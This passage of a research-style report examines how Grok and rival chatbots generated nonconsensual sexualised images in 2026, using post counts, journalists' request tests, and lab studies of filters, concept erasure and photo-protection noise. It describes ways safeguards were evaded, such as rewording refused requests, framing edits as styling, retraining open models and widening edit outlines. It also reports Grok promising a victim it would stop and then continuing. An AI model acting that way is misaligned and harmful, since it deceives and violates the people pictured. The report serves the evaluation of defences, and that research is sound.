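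Oh also found that the other leading websites for AI undressing averaged 79 new images an hour. This comparison gives a fair idea of how unusual X was as a place to publish such pictures, but the categories may not match, since Grok's number includes pictures that were merely suggestive. Conger and colleagues compared Grok's output with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok would have passed that number in under seven hours at Oh's rate, but many of its pictures were much milder than the forum's videos.

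### What the counts left out

None of the four estimates measured consent. CCDH states that it did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had altered a real person's picture or whether that picture was already sexualised. An image of a woman in a bikini would count as sexualised even if she had only asked Grok to put a sunset behind her own beach photograph, or if Grok had invented her.

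The definitions also exclude some abuse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the follow-up to Bouchaud's report, gives the example of editing out a Muslim woman's hijab, which can violate her without showing her in minimal attire. *Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), looked at 1,625 abusive requests to Grok and found that requests about men were less often sexual and commonly aimed to humiliate them in other ways.

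There is some indirect evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok that Bouchaud collected were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. The figure covers every kind of request, including questions, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photograph. Even so, it suggests that most people were not editing pictures of themselves.

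Fontana and colleagues came closer because they could read the requests. In 57 of their 1,526 confirmed cases, the users wrote as though they were the person shown, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. The researchers treat this wording only as a proxy for consent, since a user can have a friend's permission or pretend to be the person pictured. Their overall rate of about 3% of image conversations is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because they counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person, and they collected their data after X had restricted the tool.

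The number of images also doesn't show how many victims or abusers there were. The nine most active users in Fontana and colleagues' data accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. None of the January estimates established how many different people appeared in the pictures.

Counts can also miss posts deleted before researchers collect them. By January 15, only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud gathered images on January 2 that were up to eight days old, and may have missed some that had already been deleted.

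All four estimates cover only pictures that the @Grok account posted publicly. Their largest gap is the pictures that people made in the standalone app or website and kept private. For its follow-up, AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. But users had probably shared these conversations, which may be quite unlike the rest. They show that Grok could make such pictures, but can't be used to estimate how many it made.

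### Before and after the restrictions

AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10% by January 13 and 14, a drop of more than 80%. It does not give a sample size for the later figure, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. Even with a sample of only 100 images, a result of 10% would have a confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%, far below 53%.

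The number of images showing people in minimal attire probably fell even more than their share of Grok's output. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on at the same pace and nobody else had subscribed, the total number of images would have fallen by 78%, and the number showing people in minimal attire by about 96%.

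The cause of the fall in the share is less clear. The block on revealing clothing that X announced on January 14 can be responsible only if it was already partly working, as the companies' account of an earlier measure suggests. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures, the trend may have been fading, or the bad publicity may have put people off. Without a comparison group, the data can't separate these explanations.

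X's claim that violations fell by only about half could also be right if X was mainly counting more explicit pictures. Bikini edits would then have become rare while more explicit pictures declined much less. Later data from Fontana and colleagues offer some support for this reading. Only 5% of their confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 60% involved making clothes more revealing and 20% a change of pose or camera angle. Users had evidently found many other requests that still worked on Grok.

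### The most cautious reading

The Times's estimate of 1.8 million images is the lower of the two totals. Even if nine in ten of those were classifier errors, images of invented people or images that the woman herself wanted, about 180,000 would remain from nine days, and the evidence on who requested the images gives no reason to apply so large a discount. It is therefore safe to conclude that the total was well above 100,000 nonconsensual images, but not that it reached three million.

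Grok probably posted thousands of sexualised images of children. Applying Bouchaud's lower share to CCDH's total gives an interval of about 5,000 to 10,000, though this assumes that a share from the end of December also held in January. No extrapolation is needed to show that Grok posted such images, because the reviewers found 101 in one sample and 30 in the other.

By all these estimates, sexualised pictures were also a routine product of the public account. They made up between 41% and 65% of its images in the three studies with large samples, depending on the definition, and 85% by Oh's count. None of these percentages measures the share of forbidden requests that got past the filters, because the researchers could count the pictures that Grok posted but not the requests it refused. Three million sexualised pictures could have got through whether the filters stopped 30 million requests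 or almost none. Measuring that share requires sending a tool a known set of forbidden requests and recording how many it grants.

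## Outside tests of deployed tools

Journalists and researchers have sent test requests to Grok and its competitors and recorded the responses. These tests are small, usually a few dozen requests or fewer, and the testers chose the wording. But they include refusals, which counts of public posts leave out, and they can cover private chats and apps, where outsiders otherwise see very little.

### The Reuters test

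The best-documented test is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 3, 2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. As part of the test, they told Grok that the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

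Grok granted 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, from January 14 to 16, just as X was announcing its block on revealing clothing. In 31 of those 45 cases, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the aim was to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok granted 29 of 43 requests (67%).

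Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the reporters had first asked for comment five days before the second round, so xAI had time to adjust something. Two weeks after X's announcement, Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests.

Some of the 24 failures to produce the picture may not have been refusals. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others it gave no response, returned a generic error or made a picture of someone else, apparently an invented person. An output classifier withholding a finished picture might produce these results, but an ordinary fault might too. Grok therefore refused between 7% and 24% of the 98 requests.

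The warnings weren't enough to stop Grok, even though they supplied the information about consent that a filter usually lacks. One reporter in London uploaded a male colleague's photograph and told Grok that the colleague was self-conscious, then that he had been abused as a child, and finally that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept making sexualised images of him. The breakdown covers only the requests that Grok granted, so it can't show whether warnings made a refusal slightly more likely.

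Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, described a similar experience outside of testing. According to PBS, she said that Grok acknowledged her lack of consent, promised to stop making the images and then continued. A chatbot can write such a promise even if nothing in the system enforces it, particularly for requests from other users.

### What the rivals refused, and when

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to make any images, typically with a warning about consent. In January 2026, a mainstream chatbot could therefore detect a user's admission that the subject had not consented and refuse the request.

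However, people who want to abuse someone don't usually volunteer that admission, and ChatGPT and Gemini had done worse without it a month earlier. According to Mwende's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025), WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using the two chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Users traded advice on Reddit about getting past the safeguards, but they may not have needed it for swimwear. Legal Service India reports that WIRED's own simple requests worked on both tools.

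Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) notes that Google's and OpenAI's policies prohibited sexually explicit material and altering people's likenesses without consent. As written, the policies cover a bikini edit of an unwilling stranger. The system can easily apply the rule when a user says that the woman objects. When the user doesn't mention her wishes, the system has no information about her consent, and in WIRED's December test it allowed the edit.

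Google and OpenAI may also have tightened their filters in response to the Grok scandal, which broke between the two tests. Sending each tool the same photograph and edit request, once with the admission and once without, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the clean January results are good evidence that the rivals handled requests that admitted abuse better than Grok did, but weaker evidence about abusive requests that don't admit it.

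### Fixes that missed a route, a place or a person

CP24 (2026) reports that CNN's team noticed a change in Grok's public account in January, even for paying users, but that AI Forensics saw "inconsistencies" in how the public account and the private chat on Grok's website handled pornographic requests. The two had also differed earlier, when X put the public account's image tools behind a paywall. According to Futurism, WIRED found that the web version was still making extremely graphic images for free, including some of apparent children.

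xAI said that limiting image tools to subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable. But on January 15, the morning after X's announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures through the "Edit image" button on X and through Grok's website and app. It also got pictures of people in bikinis from a free account in California, according to its story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. About two weeks later, a reporter for The Verge found that the website would alter photographs for people without an account, which would make it hard for xAI to hold them accountable.

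X had restricted what its public chatbot would make, but users could still make sexualized videos too, through Grok's standalone app. Guardian journalists used the app to turn photographs of fully clothed, real women into short clips of the women stripping to bikinis, and could then post the clips on X for the same audience, Diciu reports for LBC.

In a statement quoted by DW, X said its broader block applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not name them. A tester who obtained a picture in London therefore could not be sure whether the block had failed or did not apply there. On January 26, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* found no sign of a difference between countries. Using a photograph of a reporter who had agreed, the team got transparent bikini images from both the free app and the version for verified X users.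 They got these results on a device in Britain and again when they made the device appear to be in Belgium or the United States.

Grok's explanation to CBS was that it treated the edit as fiction because it had not identified the person in the photograph. This fits the result, though it may not be the rule xAI gave it. Such a rule would protect private people least, because the system is least likely to recognise them.

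The fix may have worked better for women than for men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that when The Verge's reporter uploaded pictures of himself, Grok removed his clothes in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) says that Grok appeared to have stopped undressing women in some cases. Engadget's "maybe" is the better summary, because one man's photographs can establish that men were unprotected, but testing the claim about women would require matched requests for both sexes. X's announcement did not limit the block to women.

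Quartz reports that The Verge also found Grok might refuse a request that named a bikini, then grant one that described skimpy clothing in more general terms or asked for a different revealing garment. Rewording a refused request is the kind of circumvention xAI and Musk meant when they blamed adversarial users. But it took very little skill, and a safeguard that compared the finished picture with the original photograph would not have depended on the name of the garment.

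### Where each company draws the line

By June, the failures were no longer limited to undressing. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women. Some showed nudity or sexual acts. Others showed a partly clothed woman held captive in a giant man's fist, which is plainly sexual in context but might pass a filter that looks for bare skin. Many of the users had described what they wanted without using explicit terms.

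The website does not show the dates of such pictures, so some could predate the January fixes, although a few had appeared on X only days earlier. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. xAI removed the material after WIRED asked about it, which suggests that the company had not been searching its own public pages very thoroughly.

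WIRED gave some of the captivity requests to other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini refused one but eventually made a picture of a celebrity in the giant's hand. Claude's refusal is not comparable with the others because Claude doesn't generate or edit images.

A Guardian test published on October 1, 2026 examined whether chatbots would remove a hijab, which covers neither breasts nor hips, from a picture of a woman. The reporter used an AI-generated picture, so the test exposed nobody real. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request but refused to remove a woman's dress, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab was a head covering. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab without the woman's consent, but uncovered her hair when the reporter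 presented the request as a change of style. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), the chatbots treated the removal as a simple styling change.

After refusing to remove the dress, Grok offered a "less explicit version", which could mean underwear or a partial reveal. In January, X had said it would stop the public account from putting real people in that kind of clothing. Grok may have classed the woman as imaginary, and it had only offered to make the image, but it would be odd for a tool with a safeguard against undressing to offer a milder form of it.

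The table brings together the main results for the five tools. A dash means that no result is available for that tool.

| Tool | What the company's rules say | Plain request for a bikini edit, December 2025 (WIRED) | Sexualised edit with nonconsent stated, January 2026 (Reuters) | Captivity scene with a celebrity, June 2026 (WIRED) | Removing a hijab or a dress, October 2026 (Guardian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
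| Grok | Allow "sexual situations"; forbid pornographic likenesses of real people and abuse | — | Granted 74 of 98 | Hosted such videos | Removed hijab; refused dress, offered milder edit |
| ChatGPT | Forbid explicit images and nonconsensual edits | Granted | Refused | Refused | Removed hijab; refused dress |
| Gemini | Forbid explicit images and nonconsensual edits | Granted | Refused | Mixed | Removed hijab after rewording |
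| Meta's Llama and Meta AI | Forbid NCII | — | Refused | Refused | — |
| Claude | Makes no images | — | — | Refused | Said it would refuse |

Grok has the worst record, but results for other companies' tools depend heavily on the request. ChatGPT and Gemini refused when the user stated an abusive purpose, but had earlier made swimwear edits when the user didn't state one. In October 2026, security researchers also reported a fairly consistent way to get around the limits on nudity in recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

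Other tools have no such limit. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine models behind prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and directly asked it to undress the person, and seven did.

### What a few dozen requests can establish

One abusive picture proves that a safeguard can fail, but measuring how often it fails for Grok's users would require a representative sample of their requests. The Reuters rate of 82% applies to requests that nine reporters designed, many of them deliberately cruel. Real users might succeed more often than the reporters, because they can keep trying after a refusal, or less often, because many of them want more explicit pictures than Reuters requested.

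A test in which a tool refuses every request proves less than one in which it fails. A tool that grants 5% of a certain kind of request would still refuse 55 in a row about one time in 17, so a tester could report a perfect record for a product that, with millions of users, makes a great many forbidden pictures. Testing single requests can also miss failures that appear only over a longer conversation. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in long exchanges covering several kinds of online harm, and about one attack in three ended with harmful content. When they put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. The audit was not specifically about image editing, so it doesn't show how often safeguards miss requests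 for sexual pictures.

News coverage probably makes the tools look worse than a random set of tests would, because refusals are less newsworthy than failures. The results also go out of date quickly because companies change their filters without announcing it, sometimes after learning from a reporter's questions which requests to block. Repeated automated tests would help with both problems. In August 2026, AI Forensics ran a prototype that automatically identified apps on Hugging Face capable of making NCII.

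These tests cannot be extended to children. In most countries, trying to make a tool produce CSAM is illegal without specific legal authorisation. Reuters and CBS used photographs of their own staff, and the strongest evidence about minors comes from pictures that Grok's users had already obtained. A tool could therefore pass every lawful outside test and still produce CSAM.

Researchers are looking for ways to audit a model without generating images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a model's parameters and internal calculations for signs that someone further trained it on abusive images. The method still needs controlled experiments, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a reporter testing a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

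## Laboratory experiments on filters, erasure and protected photographs

Researchers who run an image model on their own computers can send it thousands of requests and change one safeguard while keeping everything else the same, which outside testers of a chatbot can't do. Laboratory experiments therefore measure safeguards more precisely, but most use small or old models, and few involve editing a photograph of a real person, the task behind the abuse on X.

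### The arithmetic of a miss rate

If a safeguard misses a fraction m of forbidden requests, N such requests yield about N × m forbidden images. At a miss rate of 5%, a million requests yield about 50,000 images. If a user's tries are independent, the probability of getting at least one image in k tries is 1 − (1 − m)^k. At the same 5% miss rate, a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one.

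Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, invert the formula to calculate how many tries a user needs for a 95% chance of success. The result is 59 tries at a miss rate of 5% and 299 at 1%. An image takes seconds to make, so a user whose account stays open could make even 299 tries in an afternoon.

Real tries are rarely independent. A filter that checks only the wording will usually give the same answer to the same words, so some requests never get through however often a user repeats them. Suppose the filter misses 10% of tries by half of all users and stops every try by the other half. The average miss rate is still 5%, but only 44% of users would succeed within 20 tries. However, users who change the wording after each refusal may improve their chances with each try. Repeating the same request may also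 work, because the generator's output varies. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which tested ways of removing nudity from a model on 200 requests, found that results depended partly on the random noise from which each picture starts.

A safeguard prevents images only when people give up or lose their accounts. If every user kept trying until they succeeded, halving the miss rate would double the number of requests and leave the number of successful users unchanged.

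### Filtering the training data

A model can combine what it learned from separate pictures, so a developer who wants to prevent CSAM would also have to remove either pictures of children or sexual pictures from the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model from 2022, tried to remove sexual pictures by leaving out those with a high automatic score for sexual content, but researchers later found that the model could still make explicit images.

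Creţu and colleagues tested filtering of training data. They used two collections of captioned pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model from scratch on all the pictures and another on those left after removing pictures in which an automatic detector found children. Because trying to make CSAM is illegal, the team tried to generate a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each generated image showed this.

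Filtering made the target only somewhat harder to produce. A user of the filtered models needed 12 tries for a 95% chance of success with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger. An automated search for better wording cut those numbers to 9 and 7. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 22% per try, far above any miss rate that a developer would accept. The larger collection probably gave less protection because the detector had missed more pictures in it, an estimated 519,000 compared with about 10,000 in the smaller one. Commercial developers train on billions of pictures, so their filters would miss far more. Filtering did make the children in the images look older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8.

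People who can alter a model can undo even this much protection. After a short round of further training, the filtered models needed at most one more try than the unfiltered ones. The team also simulated a perfect filter by testing an existing model on a cartoon character introduced after the model's training ended, so the model could not have seen it. None of the prompts they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A perfect filter might therefore stop people who can only type requests, but it can't stop people who can further train an open-weight model.

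The filter also removed unintended material. On the larger collection, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds and drew mothers as older and more often in the style of a painting. A more selective detector solved some of these problems but caused others.

These results carry over only partly to nudification. The model has to invent only the body, so the pictures to filter out are nudes. Developers lose little data by removing them. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applied a fairly strict limit on the score for sexual content to a widely used collection and kept over 90% of the pictures. But that figure doesn't measure how many nudes remained, and developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Even a perfect nudity filter would leave in pictures of swimwear, which are enough for a model to learn bikini edits.

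### Setting a classifier's cut-off

A classifier scores each request or picture, and the developer blocks anything that scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off blocks more forbidden images but also more permissible ones. Better training can reduce both the forbidden images missed and the permissible ones blocked, but the developer still has to decide how much of each error to accept.

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. They wanted to clean training data, but a company could use the same kind of detector on uploads. The best detector that looked only at the image caught 87.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. Using captions and a long list of keywords as well raised these rates to 93.9% and 35.0%. In their test set of about 10,000 pictures, the stricter method missed about 100 pictures with children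 instead of 200 but wrongly flagged about 2,900 others instead of 900, or about 20 more wrong flags for each additional picture it correctly caught.

Suppose one request in 1,000 to a live service is forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block more than ten permissible requests for every forbidden one.

A nudity filter is most likely to wrongly block harmless pictures that resemble what it looks for. NudeNet, a free detector common in research, finds body parts and gives each a confidence score. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, female breasts, genitals or an anus. That rule would block a photograph for a breast-cancer leaflet and a painting of a nude along with a nudified picture of a classmate, but it would allow a nonconsensual bikini edit. Lowering the confidence score needed to block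 an image would block more medical and artistic pictures. It might also catch some bikini edits, but only by mistaking swimwear for nudity, so it would block ordinary beach photographs too. Developers need measured rates of wrong blocks for medical, artistic and swimwear pictures to choose a sensible cut-off, but such measurements are hard to find.

Researchers also use NudeNet to judge other safeguards, but with different confidence cut-offs. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses 0.2, *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses 0.50, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses 0.75. A body part detected with a confidence of 0.4 counts as a failure only in the first, so miss rates from different papers are comparable only if the cut-offs match. The detector seems adequate for comparing methods within one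 experiment. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, people looked at 2,000 images from each of ten methods, and their judgements agreed closely with the automatic ones.

Combining classifiers helps if they fail on different images. If the two checks in OpenAI's April 2026 test had failed independently, together they would have missed 3% of the forbidden images (0.23 × 0.13). They actually missed 4%.

### Erasing a concept from the model

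An influential early method of concept erasure, Erased Stable Diffusion (2023), changes how a diffusion model responds to a word. Write ε(x) for the model's estimate of the speckle in a noisy picture x without any request, and ε(x, c) for its estimate when the request names a concept c. The difference between the two is the direction in which the word pushes the picture. The method retrains the model so that its new estimate for c comes as close as possible to

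ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where both estimates come from the original model and η sets the strength. The word then pushes the picture away from the concept.

Erasure works best when the user names the concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen erasure methods by removing five objects, one at a time, from an older version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers then asked for each object by name, hinted at it without naming it (a jockey at a racetrack for a horse), and asked for related objects such as a donkey. The table gives averages for five of the methods.

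| Method | Target absent when named | Target returned when hinted at | Related objects still drawn, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods removed the named object more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the related ones. But some of the loss of related objects was avoidable, since SLD preserved three times as many as STEREO did, and the named object returned less often with SLD.

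Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why some damage is unavoidable. While drawing a concept, the model's internal values fall in a certain region, and the regions of related concepts overlap. Let κ be the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let ε now stand for the highest probability with which any request still produces the target, and γ for the average shift in the internal values of other concepts. Then

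γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L measures how strongly such shifts affect the picture. If there is any overlap, nobody can have perfect erasure (ε = 0) and leave everything else untouched (γ = 0). The team estimated an overlap of 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs, 3.3 times as much. When they erased each with STEREO, the internal values for related concepts shifted 3.4 times as far for dogs as for castles, close to what the formula predicts. The proof assumes that the picture changes smoothly with the internal values and that erasure must move all of the target's values by some minimum distance. The team checked the second assumption only on six methods and one object, the horse.

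They did not test nudity. Nudity presumably overlaps heavily with harmless concepts, because a nude body shares most of its features with a body in swimwear, a life drawing or an anatomical illustration. If so, erasing nudity thoroughly would also damage the model's ability to draw people. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) describes this pattern in earlier work, where aggressive methods damaged unrelated abilities while cautious ones left the concept recoverable.

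In experiments on nudity itself, researchers mostly count the body parts that a detector finds in images generated from a standard set of about 4,700 prompts. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) trained on varied descriptions instead of single keywords, which cut those counts by 44% and 52% compared with two existing erasure methods. That is a large improvement, but roughly half of the earlier methods' failures remained.

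The totals can mislead. *SAEmnesia* (2025) reports 424 detections for one older method, but 219 of them were armpits, bellies and feet. The same comparison suggests how much erasure harms ordinary image quality. A method trained against hostile prompts left only 28 detections, compared with 424 and 838 for two gentler ones, but it scored worst of the three on two common measures of quality, how closely a picture matches its caption and how closely a batch of pictures resembles real ones. The differences were modest (28.1 against 30.4 and 31.4 on the caption measure), though such averages can conceal serious damage to a few kinds of picture. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead plots how much quality each method loses as its developer strengthens the erasure, which is more useful than a single score.

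Erased concepts also return when someone trains the model further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tested several erased models after three common kinds of further training. Some methods that had strongly suppressed the concept at first did much worse afterwards, although the paper's own method held up better. This matters mainly for open-weight models. Ding and colleagues report tens of thousands of variants of these models designed to make NCII.

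A company that keeps its model private can prevent users from retraining it, but the model may still retain traces of concepts the company tried to erase. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) examined erasure methods that withstand hostile wording and found, using tests that bypassed the text, that visual features of the erased concept were still in the model. An image editor receives a photograph as well as text, so erasure that passes every text-only test might still fail in an editor.

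### Protecting the photograph: BODYBENCH

All the safeguards so far depend on the company or person running the model, but the person in a photograph can apply a protective perturbation herself. Before posting the picture, she runs software that adds a faint pattern of noise intended to make AI editing fail. The software looks for the pattern that disrupts the edit most without changing any pixel by more than a small limit.

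Several research groups had published such methods, but nobody had tested them against nudification until *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) did so in November. Earlier tests mostly kept the person and replaced the background, for example by moving someone to a gaming convention, whereas an abuser keeps the face and replaces the body. The two closest existing test sets had only 42 and 75 images, and most of their portraits ended at the chest.

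BODYBENCH covers four methods, which try to disrupt an editing model at different points:

- PhotoGuard targets the compressed version of the photograph that the model works from. It chooses the noise that brings this version as close as possible to an unrelated target.
- DiffusionGuard maximises the error in the model's first estimate of the speckle, so that the later steps build on a bad start.
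- AdvPaint disrupts attention, the calculations by which the model relates words to parts of the picture and those parts to one another.
- DiffVax uses a network trained in advance to produce the noise in one step, instead of searching for it anew for each photograph.

The first three methods could change a pixel value by at most about 3% of the full range (16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1). DiffVax has no fixed limit, and its noise was plainly visible in some settings.

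The test subjects were 648 synthetic adults in long-sleeved shirts and jeans, three for every combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. Using real people would have meant making the images that the defence is supposed to prevent. The researchers paired each picture with 11 outlines marking the area to replace, including the body, the face, the background and combinations of these. They then tried to nudify the pictures with an older version of Stable Diffusion, which the developers of all four methods had used in their own tests.

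The researchers scored the results by whether an abuser would have got what he wanted. The main measure, sexualization (S), is the share of the body that appears as bare skin, plus 1 if NudeNet finds an exposed body part. The DefenseScore is 1 − S/2, so 1 means complete protection and 0 means none. Two further measures estimate how natural the picture looks and how well the face still matches the original.

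The outline was crucial because the software adds noise based on an assumed outline. The table shows DefenseScores when the defender protects the body and the attacker uses either the same outline or a wider one with soft edges.

| Method | Same outline | Slightly wider | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
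| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only AdvPaint worked, and only when the attacker's outline exactly matched the one used to protect the photograph. A woman posting a photograph can't know what outline a stranger will use. The stranger needs no skill to use a different one, because ordinary editing software widens and softens outlines by default to make the result look seamless. When the attacker replaced both the body and the background, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.39.

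With matching outlines, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored below an unprotected photograph, so on this measure the noise made things slightly worse. AdvPaint still had an effect with a wider outline, scoring 0.74 against 0.15 for an unprotected photograph, and it kept some advantage even in the last column. Qiwei and colleagues are therefore too harsh on AdvPaint when they describe a wider outline as breaking every method, but it would be unsafe to promise anyone protection based on these results.

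Several methods also distorted the face. The body-protecting versions of PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint reduced the face-match score from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Qiwei and colleagues give the methods little credit for this because the abuser still has the original photograph and can restore the face.

BODYBENCH also helps explain why earlier results looked so much better. Developers had measured success mainly by how much the protected and unprotected edits differed, pixel by pixel, but a protected edit can have different colours and a different background and still show the person naked. Across all the tests, two standard measures of this kind had almost no correlation with the DefenseScore (−0.16 and −0.18).

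The true level of protection may be lower still, because the detectors sometimes mistook the added noise for clothing and so undercounted nudity. The researchers did not try to remove the noise before editing, although earlier work found that ordinary image processing can weaken it. They also tested only one old model, and they expect the methods to do worse against newer ones. Even a perfect version would not protect photographs that people have already posted without it.

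### Has research addressed the wrong problem?

Three of the BODYBENCH researchers also wrote a position paper on why nobody had run such a test before. In *Position*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-learning research on deepfakes concentrates on harm to viewers, who may believe something false. Researchers have therefore built detectors, watermarks and records of a picture's origin, which help people tell real images from synthetic ones. But AI-generated NCII harms the person shown whether or not anyone is fooled, and forums for sexual deepfakes often label them as fake. A reliable detector could even hurt victims of older forms of abuse, by confirming that a leaked photograph is real when they might otherwise have cast doubt on it.

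The position paper examines 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 34 never mention AI-generated NCII, five mention it in passing, and none presents a defence designed for it. But the sample favours the paper's conclusion, because the search required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark". That search was bound to find tools for establishing authenticity and likely to miss work on concept erasure, where nudity is a standard test.

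*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a larger sample. Of 389 detection papers that address a specific threat, 276 (71%) concern face swaps and similar videos of public figures, 111 concern faked voices, and one concerns intimate imagery made by the victim's peers. Raza used keyword rules without checking the results by hand, and acknowledges that the sample underrepresents computer-security conferences, where some of the relevant work appears. These weaknesses could change the count for peer-made intimate imagery, but hardly enough to alter the overall pattern.

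Raza's explanation is mostly about incentives. Researchers can freely share videos of politicians and compare their detectors on well-known test sets, but they can't do the same with intimate images of victims, and they can't lawfully collect CSAM at all. Researchers studying these harms have to design a new way of testing before they can publish, as the BODYBENCH team did with synthetic people and Creţu and colleagues did with glasses.

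Raza argues that detectors often do much worse even on a different set of public-figure videos, and that there is almost no evidence that they succeed across kinds of harm. This is a reply to those who defend the existing priorities on the grounds that a detector good enough for the best political fakes would also handle cruder abuse. Even a detector that worked perfectly on AI-generated NCII would establish only that the image was synthetic, which nobody disputes about a nudified photograph.

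A more serious objection is that prevention can't work because protective noise is fragile and determined abusers will get around it, so offering it to frightened people gives them false hope. The position paper concedes that no technical defence will be perfect, but argues that a partial one still makes abuse harder. Many abusers are teenagers or former partners with little technical skill, and some would stop if the first attempt failed.

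The arithmetic supports this reply for people who give up quickly. Someone who tries only twice succeeds 75% of the time against a safeguard with a miss rate of 50%, but about 10% of the time if the miss rate is 5%. X's paywall is some evidence that obstacles matter, since the number of pictures from @Grok fell sharply when the paywall was introduced, although paying is a different kind of obstacle from a filter. The argument is weaker for protective noise because it assumes that abusers have to overcome the defence themselves. Someone who uses an undressing app relies on the skill of its operator, who needs to find a way around the noise only once for all the app's customers.

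## Field studies of open models, undressing services and their users

Someone refused by a chatbot can download an open-weight model and run it at home, or pay a service to digitally undress the person in a photograph. Several research teams have studied these models and services, their users and the people pictured. Their findings also matter for mainstream companies, because a stricter filter on ChatGPT or Grok achieves less if the users it blocks get the same picture elsewhere.

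### Why safeguards come off a downloaded model

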